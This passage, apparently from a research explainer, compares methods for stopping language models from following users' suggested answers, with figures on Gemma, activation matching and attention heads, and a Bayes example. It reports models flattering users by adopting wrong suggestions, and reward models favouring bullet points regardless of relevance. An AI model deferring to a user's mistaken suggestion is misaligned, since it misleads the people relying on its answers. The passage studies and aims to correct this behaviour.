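Changing the targets in output matching did not solve the problem. One variant replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct one when the suggestion was right, and dropped questions where both the model's answer and the suggestion were wrong. On Gemma, this variant reduced helpful following by 24 points instead of 38, but it reduced harmful following by only 23 points instead of 30.

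The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. With activation matching on Gemma, harmful following fell by 92% when the suggestion came first, as in training, but by only 9% when it came at the end. Across the methods and models, resetting a few attention heads that carry the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, so the trained models still used much the same mechanism. These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

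When a cue is informative in use, a model should take it into account rather than be fully invariant to it. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40% and each of three other options, including B, 20%. A user then suggests B, and such users are right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other options. By Bayes' rule, B now has a probability of 64% and A has 18%, but a model trained to ignore suggestions would still answer A.

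A matching penalty also cannot train a model to rely on a cue by the right amount. By the cue-frequency identity, the penalty pushes the model towards ignoring the cue whenever the cue's frequency within a class differs between the biased data and the clean set, even if the cue is as informative in the clean set as it is when the model is deployed.

Training a model on correct answers can let it keep using a cue when the cue is useful. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The trained models maintained their performance when the suggestion was right. For reward models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the comparison a tie. This teaches the model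 to reward a feature such as bullet points only when the answer is relevant to the question.
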